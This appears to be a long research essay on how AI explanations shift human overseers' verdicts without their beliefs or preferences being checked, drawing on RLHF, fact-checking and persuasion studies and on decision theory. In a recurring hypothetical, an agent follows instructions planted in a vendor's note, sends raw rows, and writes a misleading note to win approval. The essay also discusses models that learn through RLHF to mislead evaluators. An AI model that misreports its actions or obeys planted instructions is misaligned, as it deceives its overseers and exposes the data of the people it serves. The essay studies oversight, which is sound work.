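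In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) studied a related effect on the judgments that developers use to train AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system on people's choices between pairs of its outputs or actions. Participants compared two short routes taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. The researchers first taught everyone the same scoring system, in which each move subtracted one point, a coin added one point and reaching the destination added 50.

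Even with agreed scores, people can compare two unfinished routes by different standards. One route might pick up coins while heading away from the destination, and the other might earn nothing but head straight towards it. The coin-collecting route has more points so far, while the direct route reflects better decisions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of getting people to use one standard or the other:

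- They displayed each route's value on one of the two measures, without telling people to use it. With about 40 people in each group, choices matched the displayed measure significantly better than in the control group.
- They trained people to calculate one of the measures and apply it. This also had a significant effect for both measures, with 10 people in each group. When people then had to judge routes in an unfamiliar game, only training in the simpler measure, points so far, still had a significant effect.
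- They changed the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" produced a small, significant shift towards counting points so far. Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" had no significant effect. These groups had only 9 people each.

A number on the screen might change someone's beliefs by correcting their arithmetic. The reworded question is a clearer example of salience because it contains no information about the routes, although the evidence for its effect is weaker. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues deliberately kept the scoring system the same, so their results are not evidence that fundamental preferences changed. A system trained on such choices will still learn partly from the wording of the question. The researchers therefore recommend treating RLHF judgments as survey answers, which depend on the survey's design,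 rather than as direct observations of stable preferences.

Designers can also slant explanations on purpose. *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?* (2024) evaluated a system that automatically biases its explanations to guide users towards better decisions. The guidance helped users who followed it but led some users who distrusted the AI to decide against its suggestion.

### Supplying a standard where there was none

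Sometimes the overseer has no settled preference before reading the explanation. Suppose the user asked for totals only, but the agent attaches the raw rows with the suppliers' names removed. The overseer has never considered whether anonymous rows would be acceptable. The agent writes that the restriction is meant to keep suppliers from being identified, and the overseer adopts this as the standard. Psychologists use the term *constructed preferences* for preferences that people form while answering a question. These preferences are hard to audit because there may be no earlier preference to compare them with.

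In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed people developing such standards while grading AI outputs. Nine practitioners used a tool called EvalGen to set up automatic checks on a language model's work. The model's default task was to pick out well-known people and other entities from 100 tweets and describe each in a sentence. The practitioners wrote or selected grading criteria and marked individual outputs as good or bad.

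Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also changed their criteria, which the researchers called *criteria drift*. Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of mistake, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them initially rejected any output containing an entity that was not a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most of the entities to be proper nouns. One participant wasn't sure whether a model that had to ignore hashtags could still list Nike when the tweet said "#Nike". Another twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

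Even these changes may not have involved preferences. Someone who switches from "all" to "most" may have lowered their standards, or may have learned that a stray common noun does little harm to the final product. The criteria were also presumably a means to an end, since few people care about proper nouns for their own sake. Participants changed their criteria in response to the model's outputs, which came without explanations.

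EvalGen introduced another kind of AI influence by using GPT-4 to suggest criteria. Seven of the nine practitioners asked for suggestions before grading anything, and eight were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggestions reflected what they wanted. They may have recognised criteria they already had in mind or adopted new ones as they read. Shankar and colleagues did not design their study to distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could do so by randomly giving people different lists and checking whether each group thought its list was what it had wanted all along.

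### Matching criteria the person already holds

An explanation can also influence a verdict without changing the overseer's standards, by making a request seem to meet them. Suppose an overseer usually approves files sent to approved recipients. The agent learns this and writes that it is sending report.csv because the auditor is on the approved list. In fact, the planted instructions in the vendor's note led it to prepare the file with raw rows.

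Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, tested this with 167 people and three prediction tasks: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and whether someone would want another date. People first made decisions without AI, so the researchers could estimate how much weight each person gave to different characteristics. Participants then made 50 decisions with an AI's help, each time giving an initial answer, seeing the AI's prediction with an explanation, and giving a final answer.

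The researchers left the AI's predictions unchanged but blended the weights shown in the explanations with the participant's own. Suppose the AI gives 60% of the weight to education and 10% to age, while the participant gives 20% to education and 50% to age. In an explanation that is three-quarters aligned with the participant, education gets 30% and age gets 40%. The explanation therefore gives age the most weight, although the prediction depended mainly on education. The researchers told participants about this adjustment only afterwards.

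In the income task, people agreed with the AI significantly more often when the explanations were at least three-quarters aligned with their own criteria. In the dating task, agreement rose even when the explanations were only one-quarter aligned. In the reoffending task, agreement did not change significantly, but people trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with it. According to Yang and colleagues, alignment also made participants more similar in how susceptible they were to the AI's influence.

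These results can be explained without a change in preferences. In the income task, the weight a person puts on education mostly reflects a belief about who earns more, and the researchers adjusted the explanation to fit that belief. This probably changed the participant's view of the AI, which now appeared to reason as they did. In the investment game run by Bauer and colleagues, people overrode the AI more often when they could see how it weighed the evidence. An explanation that imitates the overseer's own weights hides any difference between those weights and the AI's. An auditor could detect this by comparing the stated weights with the ones the AI actually used.

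When the researchers revealed the adjustment, 71.8% of participants objected to its use in the high-stakes task, and 95.2% said disclosure was necessary there. They were more willing to accept it in the dating task, but still expected to be told.

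## What explanations do to verdicts when the AI is wrong

Oversight matters most when the AI is wrong. To study how explanations affect verdicts in those cases, researchers ask people to check AI outputs, some of which the researchers know are wrong, and compare the verdicts of people who saw an explanation with those of people who didn't. They look for harm from *over-reliance*, which means following the AI when it is wrong more often than one would have erred without the AI.

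That definition requires a comparison with unaided work. Suppose people working alone misjudge 40 out of 100 cases that the AI gets wrong. If they still misjudge 40 after seeing its explanations, they have agreed with 40 mistakes, but the explanations added no errors. If they misjudge 55, the explanations added 15.

### Checking facts with an AI assistant

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues made this comparison at Google DeepMind. They asked online workers to judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini chatbot had written in reply to real users. Three trained fact-checkers had already rated each sentence, and the majority rating counted as the right answer.

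The assistant was a version of Gemini that the researchers had trained to check facts. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim, and judged the claims and the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took its most common rating as its answer. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that rating.

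Over all the sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual workers were right 75.1% of the time. The results below come from the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. People had more to contribute on these because the AI was right on only 60.5% of them. Similarly, if an organisation sent its reviewers only the doubtful cases, a large share of the explanations they read would support a wrong answer.

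Jain and colleagues compared ten groups of about 70 workers each. One group worked without the assistant. Eight saw different parts of its output, ranging from only search results to everything it produced, and the last saw a debate. Everyone who used the assistant read warnings that it could be misleading.

| What raters saw | Accuracy overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
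| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgments | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

(One caption in the paper gives 69.3% for unaided raters, but only 67.3% fits the results for right and wrong cases. The figure of 45% is implied by that group's overall accuracy.)

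Search results with evidence were the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. They raised accuracy when the AI was right and did not lower it when the AI was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quoted evidence may still be useful, and even correct, when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it.

Showing raters the AI's reasoning and judgments raised their accuracy most when the AI was right and lowered it most when the AI was wrong. On sentences the AI got wrong, their accuracy fell from about 60% to below 50%. Also showing the AI's confidence made little difference. Raters who saw it scored 84% when the AI was right and still over-relied on the AI when it was wrong.

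Neither a judgment shown alone nor reasoning without a judgment caused significant over-reliance. However, there is only thin evidence that a judgment must be backed up by something to mislead people. In one of the groups without significant over-reliance, the estimated harm was almost as large as in the group that saw a judgment with a confidence score, where the harm was barely significant.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of this over-reliance. In another test, the researchers offered a bonus equal to the hourly rate to raters who got at least 80% of their answers right. Unaided raters did better on the sentences the AI got wrong, scoring 67.1% instead of 61.4%. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and judgments still relied on them too much.

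In the debate condition, raters saw two of the assistant's full outputs side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. This removed the over-reliance, but raters also did no better than unaided ones when the AI was right. Raters may have ignored the debate, which was twice as long as any other form of help. The researchers had also not trained the assistant to argue both sides, so this is a weak test of debate as a method.

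### Practised raters

Jain and colleagues later ran another wave with the same pool of workers, who by then had more practice. Unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences was 74.1%, up from 67.3%. Showing raters evidence no longer made a significant difference, and raters who saw everything, including the AI's confidence, scored 70.0%, significantly worse than unaided raters. Workers could join more than one group in this wave, and the researchers compared averages rather than following individuals. Even so, an organisation that tests a form of explanation on new reviewers can't assume it will still help them a few months later.

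The effect of an explanation also depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the earlier wave, reasoning and judgments raised raters' accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 when the AI was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, the explanations would improve overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 53% of the time. With an AI that is right 88% of the time, they would raise accuracy by about 11 points, even though they would also lead raters to accept more of the AI's mistakes.

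An organisation could get that improvement more cheaply by accepting the AI's answers without review. Jain and colleagues found that, across all the sentences, assisted raters did better than unaided ones but not better than the AI alone. Human review improved on the AI only when people handled the doubtful cases and the AI handled the rest. Splitting the work this way with evidence-assisted raters reached 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

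### Checking an answer that one already knows

Reviewers usually know what the AI has concluded before they check it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied how this affects people who know that the AI is "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions with two possible answers, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a probability for each answer, questioned a chatbot for as long as they liked, and then gave new probabilities. Half first read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer. The researchers chose the questions so that the chatbot, when asked directly, answered three of the four correctly.

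Learning the answer of an AI that is right 75% of the time should multiply a person's odds on that answer by three, if they know nothing else about the case. Someone who started at 50% would move to 75%. On average, participants multiplied the odds by 3.8. Those who had read both arguments multiplied them by 2.9, and the others by 5.0.

A factor above three isn't necessarily a mistake, because nobody told participants the exact figure and a conversation can itself provide evidence. But the conversations did not make people more accurate than the chatbot. Participants were right 71% of the time, and would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted its answer.

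In an exploratory analysis, reading both arguments helped people when the chatbot's answer was wrong. It didn't significantly improve accuracy overall, and it made people's final probabilities less accurate on average. People who hadn't read the arguments trusted the chatbot more, which usually helped them because the chatbot was usually right. An organisation that scored its reviewers on average accuracy could therefore choose the method that was worse at catching mistakes.

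The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions each. For each question, they gave a probability, read a reasoned answer by OpenAI's GPT-4 (right 75% of the time), gave a second probability, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and gave a final probability. Half of them also received AI-written questions to guide their research.

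After doing their own research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. The list of questions did not make them more accurate. They were right 73% of the time with it and 74% without it. A separate group of ten people who did the research without AI were also right 73% of the time.

Someone who interprets evidence correctly should move towards the truth on average, so rising confidence in wrong answers means that people misinterpreted the evidence. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, suggesting that people became more confident in the AI's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. A wrong answer about surgery might contain five true statements and one false one, and a reader who verifies the five true ones may feel that they have verified the whole answer.

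The design can't rule out that the questions GPT-4 got wrong are also ones where a web search misleads people, whatever they believed beforehand. To test this, researchers could show some people an argument for the opposite answer before they research the same question.

### Making the explanation more persuasive

If persuasive writing causes over-reliance, more persuasive explanations should cause more of it. Before running the experiment in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues predicted that people would follow the AI more often and become less accurate as its explanations became more persuasive.

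The study's 320 participants predicted either whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a class. All saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction. The other three groups also read an explanation that the model had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Participants learned the right answer after each of their 20 decisions.

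The results did not match the hypotheses. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who read explanations tended to follow the AI more often than those who saw only its prediction, but the increase was significant only for neutral explanations. It was smaller for the extremely persuasive explanations, which used exaggerated and manipulative language that readers may not have found convincing. Readers of these explanations also took considerably longer to decide.

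In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra agreement came from cases where the AI was wrong, which fits with accuracy not changing. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time, and its explanations make people follow it in 5 more cases out of 100, whether or not it is right. Accuracy would rise by only 2 points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. If more of the extra agreement falls on wrong predictions, even that gain disappears.

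An auditor who looked for pushy language would therefore have flagged the wrong explanations in this experiment. The plain ones changed behaviour most reliably.

### More confidence in either direction

Some reviewers must judge outputs with no clear right answer. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, had 124 people label short news excerpts as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning and rate their confidence from 1 to 7. Participants then saw GPT-4o's label with either a one-sentence explanation or a longer one with three points, and answered again.

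Each excerpt's reference label was the political leaning that AllSides, a website that rates media bias, assigns to its publisher. This label is a convention and may not be true of the excerpt itself. Two trained researchers who labelled the excerpts independently matched the reference 90% and 82% of the time. The AI matched it in 49% of the tasks.

| | AI matched the reference label | AI departed from it |
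|---|---|---|
| Participants matching the reference before seeing the AI's label | 68% | 26% |
| Participants matching it afterwards | 76% | 18% |
| Average rise in confidence | 0.46 | 0.45 |

The AI drew people towards the reference label when it agreed with that label and away from it when it disagreed, and the two effects cancelled out. People's confidence rose by almost the same amount in both cases, so a supervisor could not have used confidence to find the labels that needed rechecking.

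These results can't isolate the effect of the explanations, because nobody saw a label without one. People may also feel surer of any answer after looking at the text twice. The comparison between short and long explanations is somewhat more informative. Among people who initially disagreed with the AI, 32 of 76 adopted its label after a long explanation, compared with 10 of 68 after a short one. But the group with long explanations started out less confident, and the AI's label differed between the two versions for 8 of the 60 articles.

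### How training on approval can produce misleading explanations

An AI can learn to mislead its overseers without anyone designing it to. RLHF reinforces whatever earns the raters' approval. Developers often train a second model to predict the raters' judgments and use its scores as the reward. The reward is the same whether raters approved an answer because it was right or because its explanation sounded right.

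The DeepMind results roughly indicate how strong this incentive could be. With search results and evidence, raters agreed with the AI at most 79% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong, or about 62% overall. When they also saw the AI's reasoning and judgments, those figures rose to 86% and about 55%, or about 74% overall. If a developer rewarded the assistant for agreement, it could gain about 12 points by adding its reasoning and judgments, without getting any more answers right. To gain as much with evidence alone, it would have to raise its accuracy on these sentences from 60.5% to about 87%.

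Human approval influenced which fact-checks raters saw, although Jain and colleagues did not train the assistant on these verdicts. They had trained a model on skilled fact-checkers' preferences to predict which fact-checks people would prefer. From all the runs that reached the assistant's final rating, they showed raters the one this model scored highest. Because the preferences came from skilled fact-checkers, this selection may have favoured sound reasoning, but it could also have favoured reasoning that only looked sound, including when the rating was wrong.

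*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that a model trained on an imperfect reward learned to persuade human evaluators even when it was wrong. To check whether the imperfect reward caused this, the researchers also trained the model on a perfect one, given only for correct answers to questions and for programs that passed every test.

With the perfect reward, the model became more correct, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, the reward had not improved the explanations, so evaluators often found them unconvincing and chose "unsure". A developer who tracked only approval would have missed the improvement and might have gone back to the reward that trained the model to mislead people.

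The incentive is stronger when raters see only part of what the AI did. In the invoice case, suppose the rater can read the agent's note but can't open report.csv. A note that mentions only monthly totals gets the same approval whether the file contains totals or raw rows. Training on that approval would reinforce reassuring notes without making the file safer. If the agent sometimes admitted including raw rows, and raters then rejected the request, training would also teach the agent to stop admitting it.

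A developer could reward the AI directly for changing the rater's beliefs. Recchia and colleagues describe a training method, proposed by Roger in 2024, in which an AI picks an answer, argues for it, and receives a higher reward the more likely a judge then thinks the answer is to be correct. The method is meant to create a demanding opponent for testing oversight. Recchia and colleagues did not train their AI this way, but their participants still became more confident in its wrong answers.

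### Accepting a fact or accepting a standard

Of these experiments, only the two by Recchia and colleagues recorded how probable people considered each answer, so they give direct evidence that beliefs changed, though the bonuses did not reward people for reporting their probabilities accurately. The other studies recorded verdicts, sometimes with a confidence rating, and a verdict can change because the overseer applies a different standard to the same facts.

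In one sample output, the DeepMind assistant checks whether strawberries provide a significant portion of the recommended daily amount of vitamin C. According to the evidence, an adult needs 40 mg a day and 100 g of strawberries contain 58.8 mg, so the assistant reasons that strawberries count as a good source. A rater who accepts this may have learned how much vitamin C strawberries contain. Another may have already known the figures and adopted the assistant's view of what counts as a good source. Both would mark the sentence as accurate, so their ratings wouldn't reveal the difference.

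Standards probably mattered even more for the news excerpts. When the two trained researchers disagreed, it was mainly because they set different thresholds for calling an article biased. A participant who changed a label from centrist to left-leaning might have noticed a loaded phrase that the explanation pointed out, or might have decided that a phrase they had already noticed was enough to make the excerpt left-leaning.

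Asking people how confident they are doesn't settle the matter, because a rater who reports being "completely confident" might be sure that the figures are correct or sure that they are good enough. Jain and colleagues collected confidence ratings for every sentence but did not analyse them.

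## Why verdicts alone cannot show which change occurred

Suppose an investigator knows only that the overseer rejected report.csv before reading an explanation and approved it afterwards. Under the approval rule, the odds of harm multiplied by *L*/*b* must have fallen below 1. Explanations A and B both lowered that product from 2.25 to 0.75, A by reducing the odds and B by reducing *L*.

The investigator could collect more verdicts while varying the errand's value, *b*, and note where the overseer's verdict switches. The overseer approves whenever *b* is greater than the odds times *L*, so the switching point before either explanation is 1/4 × 9 = 2.25. It falls to 1/12 × 9 = 0.75 after explanation A and to 1/4 × 3 = 0.75 after explanation B. Because the two results are the same, the switching point shows how far the overseer has moved but not whether the odds or *L* changed.

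Other variations fail for the same reason. If the investigator makes the breach twice as serious, the product rises to 1.5 in both cases and the overseer rejects. The result is the same if the file is flagged by a scanner that flags bad files twice as often as clean ones, because the flag doubles the odds.

### Rescaling beliefs and utilities together

The problem is not specific to yes-or-no decisions. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, gives a general result that the economist Edi Karni has often pointed out. Let *p*(*s*) be the probability that a person gives to state *s*, and let *u*(*x*, *s*) be the utility of outcome *x* in that state. Pick any positive number *a*(*s*) for each state, and define new probabilities and utilities:

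*q*(*s*) = *p*(*s*) × *a*(*s*) / *K*, where *K* is the sum of *p*(*s*) × *a*(*s*) over all states

*w*(*x*, *s*) = *u*(*x*, *s*) / *a*(*s*)

Dividing by *K* makes the new probabilities add up to 1. An option's expected utility is the sum, over all states, of probability times utility. In each of these products *a*(*s*) cancels, leaving *p*(*s*) × *u*(*x*, *s*) / *K*, so every option's new expected utility is its old one divided by *K*. Since *K* is positive and the same for all options, their ranking doesn't change.

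Explanations A and B are an instance of this. After explanation B, the overseer gives a bad file a probability of 0.20 and a loss of 3. Take *a* = 1/3 for the bad file and *a* = 1 for the clean one. *K* is then 13/15, the probability of a bad file becomes 1/13, and the loss becomes 9, which are the overseer's numbers after explanation A. Other values of *a* give other overseers who would make the same choices:

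| Probability of a breach | Loss from a breach (*b* = 1) | Odds × loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74.25 | 0.75 |
| 7.7% (after explanation A) | 9 | 0.75 |
| 20% (after explanation B) | 3 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The overseer in the first row thinks a breach is very unlikely but would consider it a disaster. The overseer in the last row thinks a breach is as likely as not but cares less about avoiding it than about getting the errand done.

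Giving these people more evidence about the case doesn't help an observer tell them apart. Karni and Schmeidler (1991) point out in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* that two such sets of probabilities, when updated by Bayes' rule on the same event, still differ but lead to the same choices.

### Savage's assumption

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage published a theorem that seems to contradict this, because it shows how to derive a single set of probabilities from a person's choices. He described each option as an *act*, which assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. If someone's preferences among all acts satisfy his postulates, then one probability distribution and one utility function represent them, apart from the choice of zero point and unit for utility.

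Baccelli explains that this uniqueness depends on assuming that a consequence has the same utility in every state. This assumption rules out rescaling, because rescaling divides utilities by different numbers in different states.

Under that assumption, the investigator can use bets to measure beliefs. They can offer the overseer a choice between £10 if report.csv contains raw rows and £10 if a ball drawn from an urn is red. If £10 is worth the same to the overseer whatever the file contains, they will be indifferent when the share of red balls equals *p*. That share would be one in 13 after explanation A and one in five after explanation B, so the investigator could tell the two apart.

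But overseers often have a personal stake in the answer. Suppose the overseer has already approved the file and will lose a week's pay if it contains raw rows, so £10 would be worth twice as much to them after that loss. With *p* still at 0.20, they will be indifferent only when a third of the balls are red, and the investigator will conclude that *p* is 1/3. If somebody then assures the overseer that nobody loses pay over such mistakes, the investigator will get 1/5 from the bets and wrongly conclude that the overseer's belief about the file has changed a lot.

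Economists call this *state-dependent utility*. Their standard example comes from a 1971 letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage (Aumann, 1987). Mr. Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and someone wants to learn from his bets how likely he thinks she is to survive. In one of Baccelli's versions, Smith thinks her chances are even but would get only half as much out of money if she died, so he bets as if she had a two-thirds chance of surviving. In another, nothing would matter to him after her death, so he bets as if she could not die.

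In both versions, Smith's choices satisfy all of Savage's postulates, so the investigator can't detect the problem from the choices. State-dependent utility is sometimes easier to spot. One postulate requires that the size of the prize not affect which event a person would rather bet on. Karni and Schmeidler show how this can fail for someone buying life insurance, who is indifferent to risk with money they would have while alive but cautious with money they would leave at death. In their example, one event has a 5% chance and leaves the person alive, and another has a 33% chance and leaves the person dead. The person would rather bet on the first when the prize is $100 and on the second when it is $25. An investigator who noticed this reversal would know not to infer beliefs from these bets, but finding no reversal would do little to show that such an inference is safe.

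Savage's reply to such cases was to describe the consequences more fully, as "£50 and the operation has failed" rather than "£50". Fuller descriptions also help in the invoice case, where they keep a belief about leaks from being mixed into *L* unnoticed. But they don't rescue the theorem, which requires preferences among all acts. Baccelli objects that these now include impossible ones, such as an act that yields "£50 and the operation has succeeded" even if the operation fails. In *The Pointers Problem*, the AI researcher Abram Demski similarly objects that Savage's theorem relies on judgments about situations nobody could ever face. The invoice overseer would have to rank an option in which the auditor receives raw rows from a file that contains only totals.

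Baccelli concludes that any complete solution needs information beyond choices. One option is to ask what the person would prefer if the probabilities were given, an approach Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983) developed in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*.

### When people also make mistakes

The analysis so far assumes that the overseer always picks the best option given their beliefs and preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers what people want from what they do. They describe a person by a *reward function*, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases and errors.

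"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" first shows that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner (the process that turns a reward function into behaviour). This is because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the observed behaviour anyway. Even a perfect record of what a person would do in every situation therefore doesn't, on its own, narrow down what they want.

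Scientists usually deal with this sort of ambiguity by preferring the simplest account that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann, who measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an account, argue that this doesn't work here. Two simple accounts are that people want to do exactly what they do and always succeed, and that they want the opposite and always fail. Both need little more than a description of the behaviour, so hardly any account can be shorter. A realistic account is also about as simple as its mirror image, in which both the wants and the way people act on them are reversed.

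They illustrate the ambiguity with a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand. Her opponent Bob could beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and believe, based on the odds, that his hand is weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that his hand is stronger. The second explanation reverses both her belief and her preference, but she makes the same call.

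A third possibility is that an explanation leads an overseer to approve by mistake, without changing their beliefs or preferences. Under the approval rule, an approval shows that the product of the odds and *L*/*b* is below 1. But an overseer who makes mistakes might still put the chance of a breach at 20%, still mind a breach nine times as much as they value the errand, and approve because reading a long rationale tired them, even though the product is still 0.25 × 9 = 2.25.

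The argument about simplicity has some gaps, because it depends on which programming language is used to measure length and on the conjecture that realistic accounts are more complex than the degenerate ones. People also judge each other's wants and errors all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this to mean that people share *normative assumptions* about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry. An investigator who assumes that a reviewer can't have weighed a case in half a second is also making a normative assumption, which is sensible but doesn't come from the verdict.

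### What signal detection theory can separate

An investigator who has many verdicts, and knows which outputs were harmful, can make some progress with signal detection theory. Psychologists use it to measure separately how well people distinguish good cases from bad ones (their *sensitivity*) and how readily they call a case bad (their *criterion*).

In the simplest version of the theory, the overseer forms an impression of how harmful each output is. The impressions of safe outputs and of harmful outputs each follow a bell curve. The two curves are equally wide, but the one for harmful outputs is centred further up the scale. The overseer rejects every output whose impression exceeds some cut-off. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is how far the cut-off is above the midpoint between those centres, so a higher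 criterion means a more lenient overseer.

Let *H* be the share of harmful outputs that the overseer rejects, and let *F* be the share of safe outputs that they reject, which are false alarms. Then:

sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion: *c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, *z*(80%) is 0.84, because 80% of the area under the curve lies to the left of the point 0.84 standard deviations above the mean.

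Suppose that an overseer starts receiving explanations, and detection falls from 80% to 60% while false alarms fall from 20% to 8%:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs rejected | 80% | 60% |
| Safe outputs rejected | 20% | 8% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.68 | 1.66 |
| Criterion (*c*) | 0 | 0.58 |

Sensitivity has hardly changed, so the overseer has become more lenient but no better at telling harmful outputs from safe ones. Accuracy would make the overseer look better at this. If 10% of the outputs are harmful, the share of correct verdicts rises from 80% to about 89%, because the overseer now approves more of the safe outputs, which make up the other 90%.

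The theory doesn't explain why the overseer became more lenient. For someone who weighs each case by the approval rule, the best criterion is:

*c* = −ln(base odds of harm × *L*/*b*) / *d′*

The base odds are the odds that an output is harmful before the overseer looks at it. The formula contains the same product as before, so it has the same ambiguity. A criterion of 0 means the product is 1, as it would be for an overseer who thinks 10% of outputs are harmful and minds a harmful one nine times as much as they value a safe one. If the criterion rises to 0.58, the product falls to about 0.38. The overseer may now think only 4% of outputs are harmful, or they may still think 10% are, but mind a harmful one only 3.5 times as much as they value a safe one.

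Third, the explanations could make every output look somewhat safer, whether or not it is safe. Both curves then move down together while the cut-off stays where it was. The investigator would again calculate a higher criterion, although the overseer's beliefs about individual cases had changed while the base rate and *L* had stayed the same.

A change in sensitivity, the ability to tell cases apart, is more informative. Someone who has the same evidence but cares less about harm will approve more cases of every kind, with no change in sensitivity. But people who care less may also read less carefully, so a change in preference can also lower sensitivity.

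Sensitivity and criterion can also change together. In the invoice study by Hossain and colleagues, the approval rates imply a sensitivity of about 1.3 with the conventional prompt and 1.8 with the consequence ledger, and a criterion of about 0.75 and 0.2 respectively. Reviewers who used the ledger were better at recognising breaches and also stricter. They may have been stricter because they thought breaches were more common or because they minded them more. These figures are rough because they pool different people's answers and assume curves of equal width, which two percentages aren't enough to check.

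### Whether the question has an answer

All of this assumes that the overseer has a definite *p* and a definite *L*, and that the difficulty lies in finding them. Demski rejects such a sharp division between beliefs and values. In one of his examples, a person tries to keep the ghosts of their ancestors happy, and their reasons for being honest, working hard and not murdering relatives all involve the ghosts. If they then learn that there are no ghosts, they might still value honesty and hard work, they might drop everything they had justified by ghosts and keep only simpler things such as physical pleasure and beauty, or they might keep some of the old values and drop others.

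If the person already had a settled way of responding to this news, an investigator could count that way of responding as part of their values. Demski supposes that they had none and wouldn't trust their first reaction. In that case, there may be no fact about what they valued independently of their belief in ghosts.

Similarly, an overseer who has always treated suppliers' prices as confidential might learn from an explanation that competitors can work out most of those prices from published totals. The overseer might then decide that sending the raw rows does little harm, or that the totals should have been confidential too. It is hard to say which conclusion follows from their earlier concern for confidentiality.

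Constructed preferences raise the same doubt on a smaller scale. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people assessed their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. If an overseer gives *L* as 9 when asked about the suppliers first, but as 5 when asked about the auditor's deadline first, the overseer may have had no single *L* for an explanation to change.

These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could divide a whole mind into beliefs and values, but an investigator of explanation B doesn't need to. The belief at issue is whether one file contains raw rows, which anyone can check by opening it. The investigator can also describe what would happen after a breach and ask how many times worse that would be than a failed errand. If the answers range from 8 to 10 depending on the wording, the approval threshold ranges from about 9% to 11%, and a jump to 25%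 after explanation B is easy to see. If they range from 2 to 15, the investigator can't tell whether explanation B changed anything, and should report that.

An overseer's beliefs can also help other people make decisions when the verdict alone cannot. In Baccelli's telling, Mr. Smith is a surgeon, and his wife wants to know what he thinks of her chances before she agrees to the operation. His bets would mislead her, because they also reflect how much he would value money if she died. Similarly, suppose a second reviewer of report.csv has no time to inspect the file and considers a breach nine times as bad as a completed errand is good. If the first overseer approved the file after explanation A and reports a 1/13 probability of a breach, the second reviewer should approve it too, but if the first overseer approved it after explanation B and reports 1/5, the second reviewer should reject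 it.

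## Measuring beliefs and preferences separately

An investigator has to collect more than verdicts to tell explanations A and B apart. Economists have the same problem, and they have usually assumed that people's expectations are correct and inferred their preferences from their choices. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, argues that this assumption is often implausible and that researchers should ask people for their probabilities instead.

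One of his examples is the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. After a rejection, neither player gets anything. Proposers often offer half, which experimenters have taken as evidence that people value fairness. Manski shows that a selfish proposer may make the same offer, depending on what they expect the other player to accept. With £10 to divide, his formulas give these offers:

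| Chance of acceptance, as the proposer sees it | Selfish proposer offers | Fair-minded proposer offers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for an offer of nothing, rising to 100% for half | £2.50 | £5.00 |
| Zero for an offer of nothing, rising to 100% for half | £5.00 | £5.00 |
| Zero for an offer of nothing, rising to 100% only for the full £10 | £5.00 | £6.67 |

Someone who sees an offer of £5 can't tell whether the proposer is selfish. Asking what the proposer expects would answer this in the top and bottom rows, but in the middle row the investigator would also have to change the situation, for instance by telling the proposer how likely each offer is to succeed.

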